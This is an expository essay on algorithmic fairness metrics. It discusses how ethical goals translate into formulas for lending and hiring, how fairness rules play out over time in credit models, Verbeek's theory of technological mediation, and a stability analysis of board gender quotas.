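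Another problem is that the false positive rate is a share of the people who would default, and they may be much more common in one group. Suppose the rate is 20% in both groups, but 10% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would default. Harmful loans then go to 2% of applicants in group 1 and 8% in group 2. The false positive share would show this difference, although it also ignores the benefits of loans that people repay.

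Equalising false positive rates can fail to optimise the welfare of the marginalised group, although Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think it very likely that it will. In the loan example, the 80% cut-off is best for group 2, but the false positive rates there are 50% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. At the 90% cut-off they are nearly equal, at about 8% and 7%. They are exactly equal only if the bank lends to nobody or to everyone, and lending to everyone is the worst option for group 2.

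The example is invented, so it does not show how often real lenders would face the problem. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also propose a fallback of maximising the marginalised group's financial position directly. This is closer to what Rawls asked for, but it makes the false positive rate only a convenient substitute for the actual measure of fairness. They defend the substitute partly on the grounds that engineers already have methods for training models to satisfy such metrics.

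Applying Rawls to a bank also requires some caution. He wrote his principles for the main institutions of a society, though Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that his ideas extend further. And a bank sees only its own applicants, so the group that does worst among them may not be the least advantaged group in society.

### Testing the translation

Jacobs and Wallach compare fairness metrics to the measuring instruments of social science, and this comparison provides a way to check the translation of an ethical goal into a formula. Social scientists ask whether an instrument is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results, and whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what they intended.

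Metrics are less reliable for small groups, as Ferrara found with standard audits. If a bank measures a false positive rate of 20% among 50 people who defaulted, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points in either direction. A ten-point gap between two groups of this size could therefore reverse the next year by chance.

The table applies several aspects of validity to a bank that wants to help families build lasting credit and has chosen equal approval rates as its metric.

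| Aspect of validity | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Face | Is the metric plausible at first sight? Approval rates are, since a family needs credit to build a record. |
| Content | Does it cover the whole goal? It leaves out repayment, so it misses the word "lasting". |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing, such as families' credit scores five years later? |
| Discriminant | Does it also respond to something unrelated? The gap might close because richer members of one group started to apply. |
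| Predictive and hypothesis | Is it related to other outcomes in the way the bank expects, such as cheaper loans for these families later? |
| Consequential | What happens when staff use it? They might match approval rates by offering families small, expensive loans. |

Equal approval rates don't capture the content of the bank's goal, so the bank should change the formula or add to it. Checking the formula against the goal may also show that staff disagree about the goal itself. For example, some may think "lasting credit" means a good credit score, while others think it means owning a home.

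A formula that seems plausible at first can be badly misleading. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) describe two groups, one of which is more likely to develop a deadly disease because its members live where nutritious food is hard to get. A hospital might consider this difference unjust and therefore decide to give both groups preventive treatment at the same rate. To do so, it would have to diagnose fewer people in the higher-risk group, and some who need treatment would not get it.

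The records used to calculate a metric also need checking. In an example that Weerts and colleagues take from Binns, bank clerks give men more time than women to pay, so women's records contain more late payments. Those records could show the bank satisfying equal opportunity perfectly even while it refuses women who pay as promptly as the men it accepts.

### What a formula can leave out

A single conception may need several metrics. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that Rawlsian equality of opportunity also requires good schooling and extra support for disadvantaged groups, which no measure of a hiring algorithm would show. A standard metric may not capture even the harm from mistakes. Weerts and colleagues imagine a classifier that is equally accurate in two groups but makes only false positives in one and only false negatives in the other. If both errors are equally bad for the people concerned,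 the harm is equal, but the classifier violates equalised odds. When a goal requires several metrics, the impossibility results may prevent the decision-maker from satisfying them all, so the metrics also need to be ranked by priority.

Other claims concern the procedure. An employer that hired by lottery would give everyone the same chance and satisfy demographic parity, but applicants could reasonably complain that it had ignored their merits. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore separate procedural from distributive fairness. They think a concept is worth splitting when its parts have distinct functions, and suggest that sufficient accuracy in predicting job performance might measure the procedural part. That measure seems too narrow, because an employer could predict performance very well and still refuse to give rejected applicants reasons or hear their appeals. A written requirement to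 do both would protect applicants better than another metric.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their template. In Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, a distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged what they have by just means, whatever pattern results. An analyst cannot test this by comparing average benefits. Averages can also conceal large differences within a group.

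Parity metrics also have the problem that a decision-maker can satisfy them by making one group worse off and helping nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling down objection to equality. Suppose that a medical test detects 90% of sick people in group 1 and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In group 2 the figures are 80% and 20%, and nobody knows how to improve the test for group 2. A hospital can satisfy equalised odds by ignoring the test for a random quarter of group 1 and tossing a coin instead. The detection rate in group 1 falls to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, which is 80%, and the share of healthy people wrongly flagged rises to 20%. The hospital now misses twice as many sick people in group 1, with no benefit to group 2.

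Software that enforces a fairness metric can make a model perform worse for one group without anyone intending it. Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that satisfies equalised odds by using different cut-offs for different groups and, where necessary, choosing at random between two cut-offs. Weerts and colleagues show that when a model is less accurate for one group, this method can equalise the error rates only by lowering performance for the other group. They also object that random decisions treat identical people differently and make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

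Baumann gives an example in which equal treatment rates could harm both minority and majority patients. A new drug improves the last year of life for cancer patients who tolerate it. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years compared with a patient who takes the drug without side effects, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. The drug is worth taking only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Minority patients have lower chances on average because the clinical trials did not represent them well. If the hospital already treats everyone whose chance is above 50%, it can equalise the rates only by treating minority patients who are likely to be harmed or by refusing majority patients who are likely to benefit. A minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.56 healthy years with the drug and 0.4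 without it.

The objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If an employer can hold only 20 interviews, wrongly rejecting someone from an advantaged group frees a place for someone else. Weerts and colleagues suggest that past injustice might then justify accepting some extra mistakes in the advantaged group. Where there is no such competition, a decision-maker can require that the fairness rule leave no group worse off than it would be without the rule. Better still, the decision-maker could collect data to improve the model for the group it serves badly. A parity metric can help reveal that problem, even where the model should not be made to satisfy the metric.

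### Decision trees and direct optimisation

Many practitioners want a quicker way to choose a metric, and several researchers have drawn decision trees for them. One of the best known accompanies Aequitas, an audit toolkit that Pedro Saleiro and colleagues released in 2018. The user first chooses whether to focus on representation or on errors. A user who focuses on errors then specifies whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. For a punitive intervention, the tree leads to the false positive rate, the false discovery rate or the false positive share, depending on whose treatment matters most. For an assistive one, it leads to the corresponding measures of false negatives. The questions in the Fairness Compass, by Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki, include whether a policy calls for correcting existing inequalities, whether reliable records of the true outcome exist and which errors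 matter more.

These trees are easy to use, and the answers leave a record that others can challenge. But the user can only reach a metric that is already on the tree. Some questions also fit real decisions poorly. A loan, for example, is both assistive and punitive, because it helps a borrower who repays and hurts one who defaults. A bank that worried about defaults and followed the punitive branch would reach one of the three false positive metrics. In the loan example, all three are closer to parity at the 90% cut-off than at 80%, so a bank using any of them would choose the 90% cut-off, which is worse for both groups.

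Recent work optimises people's benefits directly instead of using the standard metrics. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) scores each decision rule on its value to the decision-maker, such as a lender's expected profit, and on how it distributes benefits among the people subject to the decisions. It then calculates many possible rules and keeps those for which neither score can improve without the other getting worse. On a data set of German loans, the rules that best combined accuracy with equal opportunity covered only a small and often inferior part of the combinations of scores the lender could achieve.

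In that data, how much utility the lender gave up for fairness depended heavily on the pattern of justice. When different groups could have different rules, the lender could follow maximin and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Removing all inequality in benefits left it with less than 75%. These figures depend on the values Gupta and colleagues assigned to loans and defaults, which they do not present as moral recommendations. An American lender would also have legal trouble using a separate cut-off for each group.

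As their title suggests, Gupta and colleagues want the parties to see the possible trade-offs before they choose a rule. This helps them learn what a goal would require them to give up, but it also lets a lender look at the results and then claim to hold whichever theory of justice costs it the least money. As with fairness hacking, the remedy is for the lender to publish its goal in advance, but here it should also publish its estimates of benefit.

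In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider all possible rules and prove that the best trade-offs always come from a fixed cut-off for each group on people's chances of success. Their proof covers a broad class of fairness measures based on average benefits. Gupta and colleagues had found that adding randomness near the cut-off often improved the trade-off between profit and equality. The two results are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues compared randomised rules only with cut-offs that favour people with higher scores, whereas Wilms and Heitz also allow cut-offs that favour people with lower scores.

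Those reversed cut-offs can produce strange decisions. Suppose a bank wants approved borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate, but applicants in one group are safer. It could close the gap by refusing the safest people in that group and lending to riskier ones. Someone refused a loan for being too reliable would have an obvious complaint, even if the rule was optimal under the formula. The bank could prevent this by adding a condition that it never refuses a person while approving a riskier member of the same group. That condition may reduce its profit or the equality between groups, and the bank has to decide whether to accept that.

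## Modelling what a fairness rule does over time

If a bank approves loans for two groups at equal rates and many members of one group default, that group may end up with worse credit records. When those people apply again, the bank has to relax its standards further to keep the rates equal. Decisions can also distort the records that later decisions rely on. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes research on predictive policing in which sending more officers to an area led to more reported incidents there, which then seemed to justify sending even more officers.

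This is why Schwöbel and Remmers end their procedure with a model of downstream effects. As an example, they use the lending model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, in which Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) tested whether common fairness metrics help the groups they are supposed to protect.

### A one-step model of lending

The model has a disadvantaged group, A, and another group, B. Everyone has a credit score x, and π(x) is the share of a group with that score. The bank's selection rule τ(x) is the chance that it approves someone with score x, usually 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. The probability that this person would repay is ρ(x). Repaying raises the score by c₊ points and defaulting changes it by c₋, a negative number, so the expected change for someone who gets a loan is

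Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

People whom the bank refuses keep their scores. The average change for the whole group is therefore

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x)

Liu and colleagues call the result improvement when Δμ is positive, stagnation when it is zero and decline when it is negative. They look only one round ahead, because over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than anything the bank does.

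In their simulations, c₊ is 75 and c₋ is −150. The expected change is then 225ρ(x) − 150, so borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit is proportional to ρ(x) − 4(1 − ρ(x)), which is positive only when ρ(x) is above 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in borrower's score |
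|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | +52.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 60% | −1 | −15 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

A bank that lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying refuses some who would benefit. Loans to people whose chance is between two thirds and 80% lose the bank money but raise the borrowers' scores on average. Below two thirds, the bank still loses money and the average borrower's score falls too.

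If the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers', lending purely for profit cannot lower a group's average score. But a lender that lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan would break even at a 50% repayment rate, and could profit from loans that leave borrowers worse off.

### When fairness rules help and when they harm

Group A is an invented group of 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 30 have 60% and 30 have 50%. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

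| Share of group A approved | Average change in score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | What the bank would choose for profit |
| 40% | +12 | The best rate for the group |
| 50% | +10.5 | No better than lending for profit |
| 70% | +7.5 | Improvement, but less than from lending for profit |
| 90% | 0 | Stagnation |
| 100% | −3.75 | Decline |

The sizes of the groups partly determine where a fairness rule puts the bank on this curve. Suppose that 95% of group B have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Under demographic parity, the bank chooses the common approval rate with the highest total profit. If B has 160 members, raising the rate from 20% to 40% earns 16 more from B and loses 10 on A. Raising it further to 70% would earn another 24 from B but lose another 30 on A, so the bank stops at 40%, which happens to be ideal for A. If B has 1,000 members, the extra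 profit from B outweighs the losses on A up to a rate of 95%, so the bank approves 95% of each group and A's average score falls by about 1.9 points.

Equal opportunity gives similar results here. The bank approves 40% of group A when group B is small and about 96% when B is large. With a large B, A's average score falls by about 2.4 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that either metric can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is always better for the disadvantaged group. But they identify three conditions that together favour equal opportunity: the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that A's is shifted down, and lending to everyone above A's average score would raise that average. Under these conditions, demographic parity causes decline while equal opportunity causes improvement for some group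 sizes, and the reverse never happens.

Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group, A, than it would if it sought only profit. This can happen when A is sharply divided between very safe and very risky applicants. The bank may already approve nearly all of A's good borrowers, a larger share than in group B, even though it approves fewer people from A overall. To equalise the two shares, it may turn away good borrowers in A.

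To see which of these possibilities real scores would produce, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and data on how often black and white borrowers with each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as lending for profit did. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered the average. The bank then needed about a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so lending for profit excluded many more people who would have gained from a loan, and a rule that required more lending was more likely to reach them.

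A fairness rule helps in more cases if the bank underestimates group A's scores, because the bank then lends to too few of the group's members. A bank with good reason to think its scores for a group are too low therefore has less reason to fear lending that group too much.

### Hidden qualifications, colleges and generations

Later models drop some of these simplifications. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) assume that the decision-maker cannot observe a person's true qualification, only noisy signs of it, such as a school grade. They study where the share of qualified people in each group eventually settles, and find that the same fairness rule can have opposite effects in different settings.

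For example, suppose that each year 10% of a group's unqualified members become qualified and 10% of its qualified members cease to be. The group settles at 50% qualified. Now suppose a fairness rule gets more of the group hired. If this gives people useful experience, so that 15% of unqualified members become qualified each year, the qualified share rises to 60%. If easier hiring instead weakens the incentive to train, and only 5% become qualified each year, the share falls to a third. The rule's formula is the same in both cases, so a decision-maker can learn which one applies only from evidence about how people respond.

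Schwöbel and Remmers discuss two models that follow the effects further. Sampath Kannan, Aaron Roth and Juba Ziani (2019) modelled a college whose graduates then look for work, and considered two goals the college might have. One is that equally suitable graduates should be equally likely to be hired, whatever their group. The other is that employers should have no reason to take a graduate's group into account. In general the college cannot achieve both, partly because grades measure ability imperfectly. An employer who knows that the college accepted lower test scores from one group may infer that a graduate from that group is less able than a graduate from the other group with the same grades.

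Hoda Heidari and Jon Kleinberg (2021) modelled opportunities that pass from parents to children. They aimed to maximise the number of people who receive an opportunity and succeed. The best policy favoured disadvantaged applicants when successes were counted across generations, but not when only one generation was counted. For example, if a well-off applicant has an 80% chance of succeeding at university and a poorer one has a 70% chance, choosing the well-off applicant produces 0.1 more expected successes now. But that applicant's children will be well off in any case, whereas the poorer applicant's children will be well off if their parent succeeds. If the poorer applicant has two children who later get places, the expected gain is 2 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.14 successes, which is more than the 0.1 lost at the start.

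That argument for affirmative action relies on an estimate of how much parents' success helps their children, and on a decision to give future people's success as much weight as present people's. It needs no premise about equality, because every success counts the same.

### Lending simulations from 2026

Rejection can also discourage people from applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulation in which approvals encourage members of a group to apply again and wealthier groups apply more often. The simulation starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose characteristics come from an American income data set, and the men are richer on average. The lender learns a policy by trial and error.

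When the lender aimed for profit and equal opportunity, it soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly the same rate, and the fairness condition stopped affecting its decisions. Men went on to file about four times as many applications as women, and the final wealth gap was only 8% smaller than with no fairness condition. When the simulation instead penalised the wealth gap, the gap almost disappeared and the lender kept about two thirds of its maximum profit. An audit of approval rates would have missed the problem, because such an audit covers only people who apply.

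But aiming at wealth did not always produce equality. In another version, the lender tried to maximise the poorer group's wealth. Women's wealth then grew about ten times as much as men's, and the gap became more than twice as large as when the lender pursued only profit. Palit and colleagues also assume that a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. Lending too much can therefore never hurt anyone in their simulation, although Liu and colleagues identified this as the main danger. The simulation is good evidence that equal approval rates can coexist with growing inequality, but much weaker evidence about whether wide lending is safe.

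Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask how fairness affects the lender later on. Their lender minimises

(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to fairness. Unfairness here means the rejection rate of the group that fares worse. On existing data, raising λ can only increase the lender's loss or leave it unchanged. But people just below the cut-off who get a loan and repay it become better customers, so a fairer rule may cost the lender less when they return.

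They tested this with the same 2003 credit scores. With 75 points for repaying, −150 for defaulting and −50 for being refused, for any weight below about 0.19 there was a larger weight that would later have made the lender or the worse-off group better off without making the other worse off. At a weight of about 0.19, the cut-off for black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. The result was different when the lender tried to equalise the two rejection rates, because it then also raised the cut-off for white applicants. They were the majority, and the profit it lost on them outweighed the later gains.

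### The data problem

These findings depend on the effect function, the part of the model that translates a decision into a later change in someone's life. In most of this work, researchers assume it. The general formula for the borrower's break-even point in the model of Liu and colleagues is

ρ = −c₋ / (c₊ − c₋)

If a default lowers a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, borrowers break even at a 50% chance of repayment, and lending to everyone in the invented group A harms nobody on average. If it lowers the score by 300 points, borrowers break even at 80%, as the bank does, so no loan below the bank's cut-off would help them on average.

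The penalty for refusal matters just as much. Liu and colleagues set it at zero because a refused application lowers a real credit score only slightly compared with a default. With the 50-point penalty that Valdrighi and colleagues use, a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal when 225ρ − 150 > −50, or when ρ is above about 44%. Everyone in group A would then be better off with a loan. Two analysts with the same applicants and the same goal could therefore give a bank opposite advice because they chose different penalties for refusal.

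Records that follow the same people through successive decisions could settle some of this, but neither of the 2026 lending studies uses them. Both begin with real data from one period and simulate what happens next, as Zhang and colleagues also did. The credit data show who fell behind on debts in the following 18 months or so, but not how a particular loan changed anyone's later score. *FairSense* (2025), a tool that simulates the long-term fairness of lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing, also relies on models and data from earlier research.

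Palit and colleagues explain that ordinary credit data cannot show how people would respond to a different approval rule, because a lender collects the data under a single rule. The data also lack outcomes for refused applicants, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) includes this gap in its model of repeated decisions. Experimenting on real applicants would help, but it could mean using rules that the researchers expect to harm a protected group, which is hard to justify and may break lending law.

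Schwöbel and Remmers are more optimistic and think organisations could easily provide data that track populations over time, though they acknowledge the privacy risk. However, even a perfect record of borrowers' lives would not isolate the effect of a loan. If borrowers' credit scores rose by 40 points after a loan, while those of similar people without one rose by 30, the loan may have contributed only 10. A bank could estimate the effect by comparing applicants just above its cut-off with those just below it, who are alike in most other ways. That would show what loans do for people near the cut-off, but demographic parity might require lending to people far below it. A small trial among applicants whom the bank expects to benefit seems easier to defend than an experiment on defendants seeking bail, and it would measure at least one number that modellers would otherwise assume.

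### What should improve, and who has reason to care

Even with perfect data, somebody has to choose which variable the rule should improve. Liu and colleagues use credit scores, which are easy to measure and affect people's access to housing and further loans. But a credit score mainly predicts whether someone will repay, and it can move in the opposite direction from well-being. A family that borrows for medical treatment and then defaults may be glad it took the loan, while another family's score will go up if it repays on time, even if it had to go without heating to do so.

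An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the invented group A, lending to the 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying raises their average score by 7.5 points, but about 14 gain 75 points each and about six lose 150 each. Someone who thinks losing a point matters one and a half times as much as gaining one would put the borrowers' break-even chance of repaying at 75%, and would refuse all 20. Those applicants might object that they should be the ones to decide whether to take the risk.

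The lender's own measure of success can be even more misleading. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repaying does not raise a score and defaulting lowers it by 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more black applicants who were likely to default, and their later chances of repaying fell. Yet a lender that judged itself by accuracy appeared to do better, because once those borrowers' scores had fallen, fewer of the people it refused would have repaid. A lender that counted only profits and losses on the loans it made saw no such improvement.

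Companies may have little reason to model a fairness rule's long-term effects since, as Schwöbel and Remmers concede, they tend to plan for the shorter term. The finding that fairness can pay off later gives lenders some reason to do so, but only if they keep their customers. If a bank takes a loss on a first loan and the borrower then moves to a rival, the rival gets the benefit. A public lender, or a regulator that can require every bank to follow the same rule, can more easily count gains that no single bank would receive. Valdrighi and colleagues caution against concluding that fairness is justified only when it reduces the lender's losses.

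### Whether a model of effects can replace the metric

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach for a decision-maker with an accurate model of outcomes. The bank maximises group A's average score rather than equalising anything between groups, and gives up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the invented example, a bank willing to give up 10 units of profit would approve 40% of group A, the ideal rate, while one willing to give up 5 would approve 30%. The size of group B doesn't affect these rates, so this rule avoids the excessive lending that demographic parity caused when B was large.

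If the goal is only to make group A better off, this seems preferable to either metric, but it is less suitable if the goal is equality. At the rate that is best for A, A's average score rises by 12 points, while B's rises by about 50 because many more of B's members get loans. A decision-maker who wants to narrow the gap needs a fairness metric that applies to people's later circumstances instead of to the bank's decisions. Palit and colleagues used such a metric when they penalised differences in wealth. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) similarly considers how decisions affect people's qualifications, and finds that short-term and long-term fairness need not conflict.

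Other metrics concern what people would have to do to change a decision. Equal improvability, which Gohar and colleagues describe, requires that the people refused in each group have the same chance of reaching the cut-off with a limited amount of effort. Suppose that paying off $2,000 of debt would bring 40% of the refused applicants in one group up to the cut-off, but only 10% in the other. The bank would fail this metric even if it approved both groups at the same rate. Gohar and colleagues object that effort-based metrics measure only future effort, not how hard people have already worked.

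Some complaints do not depend on later effects. If a bank refuses a woman who would have repaid, while approving men like her, she has a grievance today even if women's average score goes up next year. The bank can measure refusals like hers with metrics such as equal opportunity as soon as it has repayment records it trusts, whereas finding out whether a family has built lasting credit may take years. In the meantime, the bank could use the model to set its cut-offs and the metric to look for good borrowers it is turning away, while also tracking how many people from each group still apply. Because the effect function is an assumption until someone checks it, the bank should also publish the score changes it expects and a date for comparing them with the real ones.

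## How formal models can change ethical reasoning

A bank that compares its predicted credit score changes with the actual ones may find that it chose a poor cut-off. It may also find that it was pursuing the wrong goal, for example if families' scores rose while their debts became harder to bear. Schwöbel and Remmers think that people can learn about their goals, as well as their cut-offs, from formal work. They claim that metrics connect the technical and ethical debates in two ways. People can use metrics to translate statements from one vocabulary into the other, and working with metrics can change what people think fairness requires.

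The claim that a formal model translates an ethical goal needs different evidence from the claim that it alters the goal. To check a translation, people can compare the formula with the goal on a range of cases and see whether both support the same results. A perfect translation would leave the goal unchanged. An alteration leaves people with a different goal from the one they held before modelling, and whether the new goal is better depends on why they changed it.

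Schwöbel and Remmers cite *Moralizing Technology*, a 2011 book by the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, in a footnote to support the idea that technology can reshape a moral question. They borrow his general idea of mediation without discussing his arguments, and call their own procedure a "technically mediated way to present issues of fairness in more appropriate terms". Verbeek's theory goes much further, but it explains how a tool could change what people think they have to decide.

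### Ultrasound and the decisions parents face

Mediation is the way a tool helps shape how its users perceive and judge a situation. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) reject much of Verbeek's theory but illustrate this part of it with a thermal camera, which shows where a house loses heat but not the true colour of its front door. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Selinger says Verbeek's 2011 book analyses how mediation affects moral reasoning and makes new moral actions possible, including some that no designer intended.

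Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. Public Discourse quotes a passage of the book in which he writes that scans of his own child "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves". The fullest analysis is in his *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008). At the time, Dutch clinics offered two routine scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the fetus's neck, which helps estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, checked the whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

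Verbeek argues that ultrasound leads parents to see a fetus as a person. An 11-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it can look as big as a newborn, and it appears to float free of its mother's body. If the scan shows its sex, parents may start calling it by name. The scanner also produces measurements and risk estimates, which lead parents to see the fetus as a patient. Seeing it as a person may discourage abortion, but seeing it as a patient whose suffering is preventable may encourage abortion.

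Either way, the parents must now make a decision about the life of their child. Refusing the scan is also a decision, especially in a society that expects people to accept it. The scan gives only a probability, so parents who got a worrying result and wanted certainty needed amniocentesis, which Verbeek says caused a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Suppose that 10,000 women each have a 1 in 400 chance of carrying a child with Down's syndrome. Testing all of them would find about 25 such pregnancies and cause about 40 miscarriages. Parents who accept the test accept that trade-off, whether or not anyone has explained it to them that way.

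Verbeek thinks parents can still make their own decisions under the technology's influence. They can use the scan only to date the pregnancy, or learn the risk so that they can prepare for a disabled child, without having the further test. He thinks freedom consists in dealing deliberately with such influences, since nobody can escape them altogether.

A fairness metric could influence a decision-maker in a similar way. A manager who receives a monthly chart of approval rates for men and women sees a gap and asks an analyst to close it. If the manager received letters from refused applicants instead, the manager might ask whether staff had explained the refusals properly. Both sources are incomplete, and the manager may not notice that the choice between them has affected which problem seems urgent.

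### The dispute over moral agency

Verbeek draws a more controversial conclusion from the ultrasound case, that moral agency "is distributed over both humans and technological artifacts". Peterson and Spahn reply that artefacts are passive. A path through an Alpine valley steers walkers in one direction, but it has no intentions, and it is the people who design or sell a device who act. They accept only that an artefact can affect whether an action is right. For example, pressing a button on a suitcase is wrong if the suitcase contains a bomb but may do no harm if it is empty.

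They also accuse Verbeek of confusing the origin of a belief with its justification. The technology available in a society may well influence its members' moral beliefs, as the Pope's opinions do, but neither influence shows that the beliefs are correct.

In the symposium that Selinger introduced, Verbeek answered similar objections from Peterson and from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. He denied that things are moral agents in their own right and agreed that they cannot bear responsibility. But he maintained that people never decide in isolation from their tools, and that designers' intentions cannot fully explain the results. Nobody developed ultrasound to change abortion practice, yet expectant parents now have a responsibility that earlier parents did not. Verbeek argued that designers and doctors who recognise this can take responsibility for how they build scanners and offer scans.

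The ultrasound example is good evidence that a tool can do more than its designer intended. But Peterson and Spahn can accept the example without calling the scanner part of a moral agent, and their point about justification still stands. Suppose a hiring team works with demographic parity for a year and comes to believe that fairness simply means equal selection rates. Mediation may explain why the team changed its mind, but the team still needs a reason that would persuade someone who had never seen the metric. Verbeek's view allows for this, since he expects people to keep using established ethical theories when they decide how to respond to a technology's influence. Schwöbel and Remmers therefore cannot rely on mediation alone and need an example in which the formal work supplied a good reason.

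### Women on company boards

Schwöbel and Remmers start their example with the aim of balancing the sexes in powerful bodies, one of the three aims in the 2013 report for the European Commission. They notice a difference between European quotas and demographic parity, the metric that seems to translate this aim directly. In the technical literature, the metric usually applies to each set of decisions separately, whereas the quotas give companies several years to comply. They conclude that such principles often work better as long-term aims than as rules for every decision. Here legal practice improved the formula, so translating from law to metric was useful too.

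Schwöbel and Remmers then imagine a government that requires gender-balanced boards immediately and enforces the balance at every later appointment. If few women meet the current criteria, companies may have to pass over better-qualified men. Colleagues may also assume that women appointed under a quota are less competent, whatever their qualifications. Schwöbel and Remmers doubt that qualified women are so scarce, because in 2019, 46% of women in the EU aged 30 to 34 had completed higher education, compared with 35% of men. That is weak evidence about boardrooms, since most graduates never become candidates for a board. They add that women on boards can act as role models and make other women more willing to compete.

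Schwöbel and Remmers change their goal because parity achieved through a quota may not last without it. Suppose the quota has to correct every round of appointments because the pool of qualified candidates never changes. The boards are balanced, but the balance would disappear if the government withdrew the rule. In probability terms, parity is not the stationary distribution of the process, the pattern it would settle into if left alone. Schwöbel and Remmers take this as a sign that the policy has failed to produce equality at work. They return to another aim in the report, improving women's ability to compete, and expect parity to follow once that aim is met.

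The formal idea may have contributed little. The aim Schwöbel and Remmers return to was the first on the report's list, so they did not discover it through modelling. The 1979 United Nations convention on discrimination against women already requires states to end such special measures once they have achieved equality of opportunity and treatment. A lawyer could have used it to object to permanent quotas without knowing what a stationary distribution is. Schwöbel and Remmers also calculate nothing in this example, although the idea of a stable state helped them rank goals that other people had already stated.

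Even that ranking depends on an ethical premise. Schwöbel and Remmers mention that balanced boards might matter for democratic reasons, because powerful bodies should resemble the people they govern. Someone who holds that view could consider a permanent quota a complete success, just as a country might permanently reserve parliamentary seats for a minority. The quota looks like a failure only to people who value parity as a sign that women and men have equal chances. They must also assume, as Schwöbel and Remmers do in a footnote, that women and men with equal chances would choose the same careers. Otherwise, a fair process could settle at some other share of women, and calculating the stable state would not show whether the process was fair.

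### What a calculation could add

With numbers, the same idea can produce a less obvious conclusion. Let s be women's share of board seats, and q their share of new appointments when no quota applies. If a fifth of the seats become vacant each year, next year's share is

0.8s + 0.2q

The share is stable when q equals s. Now suppose women already on boards help others join, as role models or by recommending them, so that q = 0.1 + 0.5s. The only stable share is then 20%, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

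A quota that raises women's share of board seats to 40% also raises q, the proportion of vacancies that boards would fill with women without a quota, to 30%. If a government takes this as proof that the quota is working and will soon be unnecessary, and so ends it, boards will fill only 30% of their vacancies with women. Women's share of seats will then fall, and q will fall with it. After ten years women would hold about 27% of seats, and their share would continue to drift towards 20%.

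The result depends on how appointments respond to the women already on boards. These invented cases all start with a share of 20%.

| Women's share of appointments without a quota | Stable share | After a temporary 40% quota |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, plus half their current share of seats | 20% | Falls back towards 20% |
| 20%, plus half their current share of seats | 40% | Stays at 40% |
| 20% while they hold under 30% of seats, 40% once they hold more | 20% or 40% | Stays at 40% |

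In the second case, something besides the quota has improved women's chances, such as better promotion earlier in their careers. Boards would approach 40% women without a quota, reaching about 33% after ten years, and the quota only speeds this up. In the third case, the temporary quota causes the lasting change by pushing boards past a threshold they would not have crossed without it.

Someone who defends temporary quotas by saying that role models will keep boards balanced afterwards is therefore assuming either a threshold or some other lasting change. Role models can have a real effect, as in the first case, without making the quota unnecessary. A supporter who learns this might accept a permanent quota or put more effort into women's earlier careers. Schwöbel and Remmers report that measures to help mothers return to work, including flexible hours and company childcare, seem to be the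 least effective of the alternatives. The calculation corrects a belief about how to achieve balanced boards, but the supporter must also decide whether balanced boards were the goal or a sign of something else.

### Board quotas in Norway and the EU

In 2006, Norway introduced a minimum of 40% women on the boards of all publicly listed companies. Schwöbel and Remmers note that this revived the debate about such measures across the EU. Meeting the minimum does not show whether more women have become able to compete for seats. Evidence of that could come from, for example, the number of women in the senior jobs that lead to board seats.

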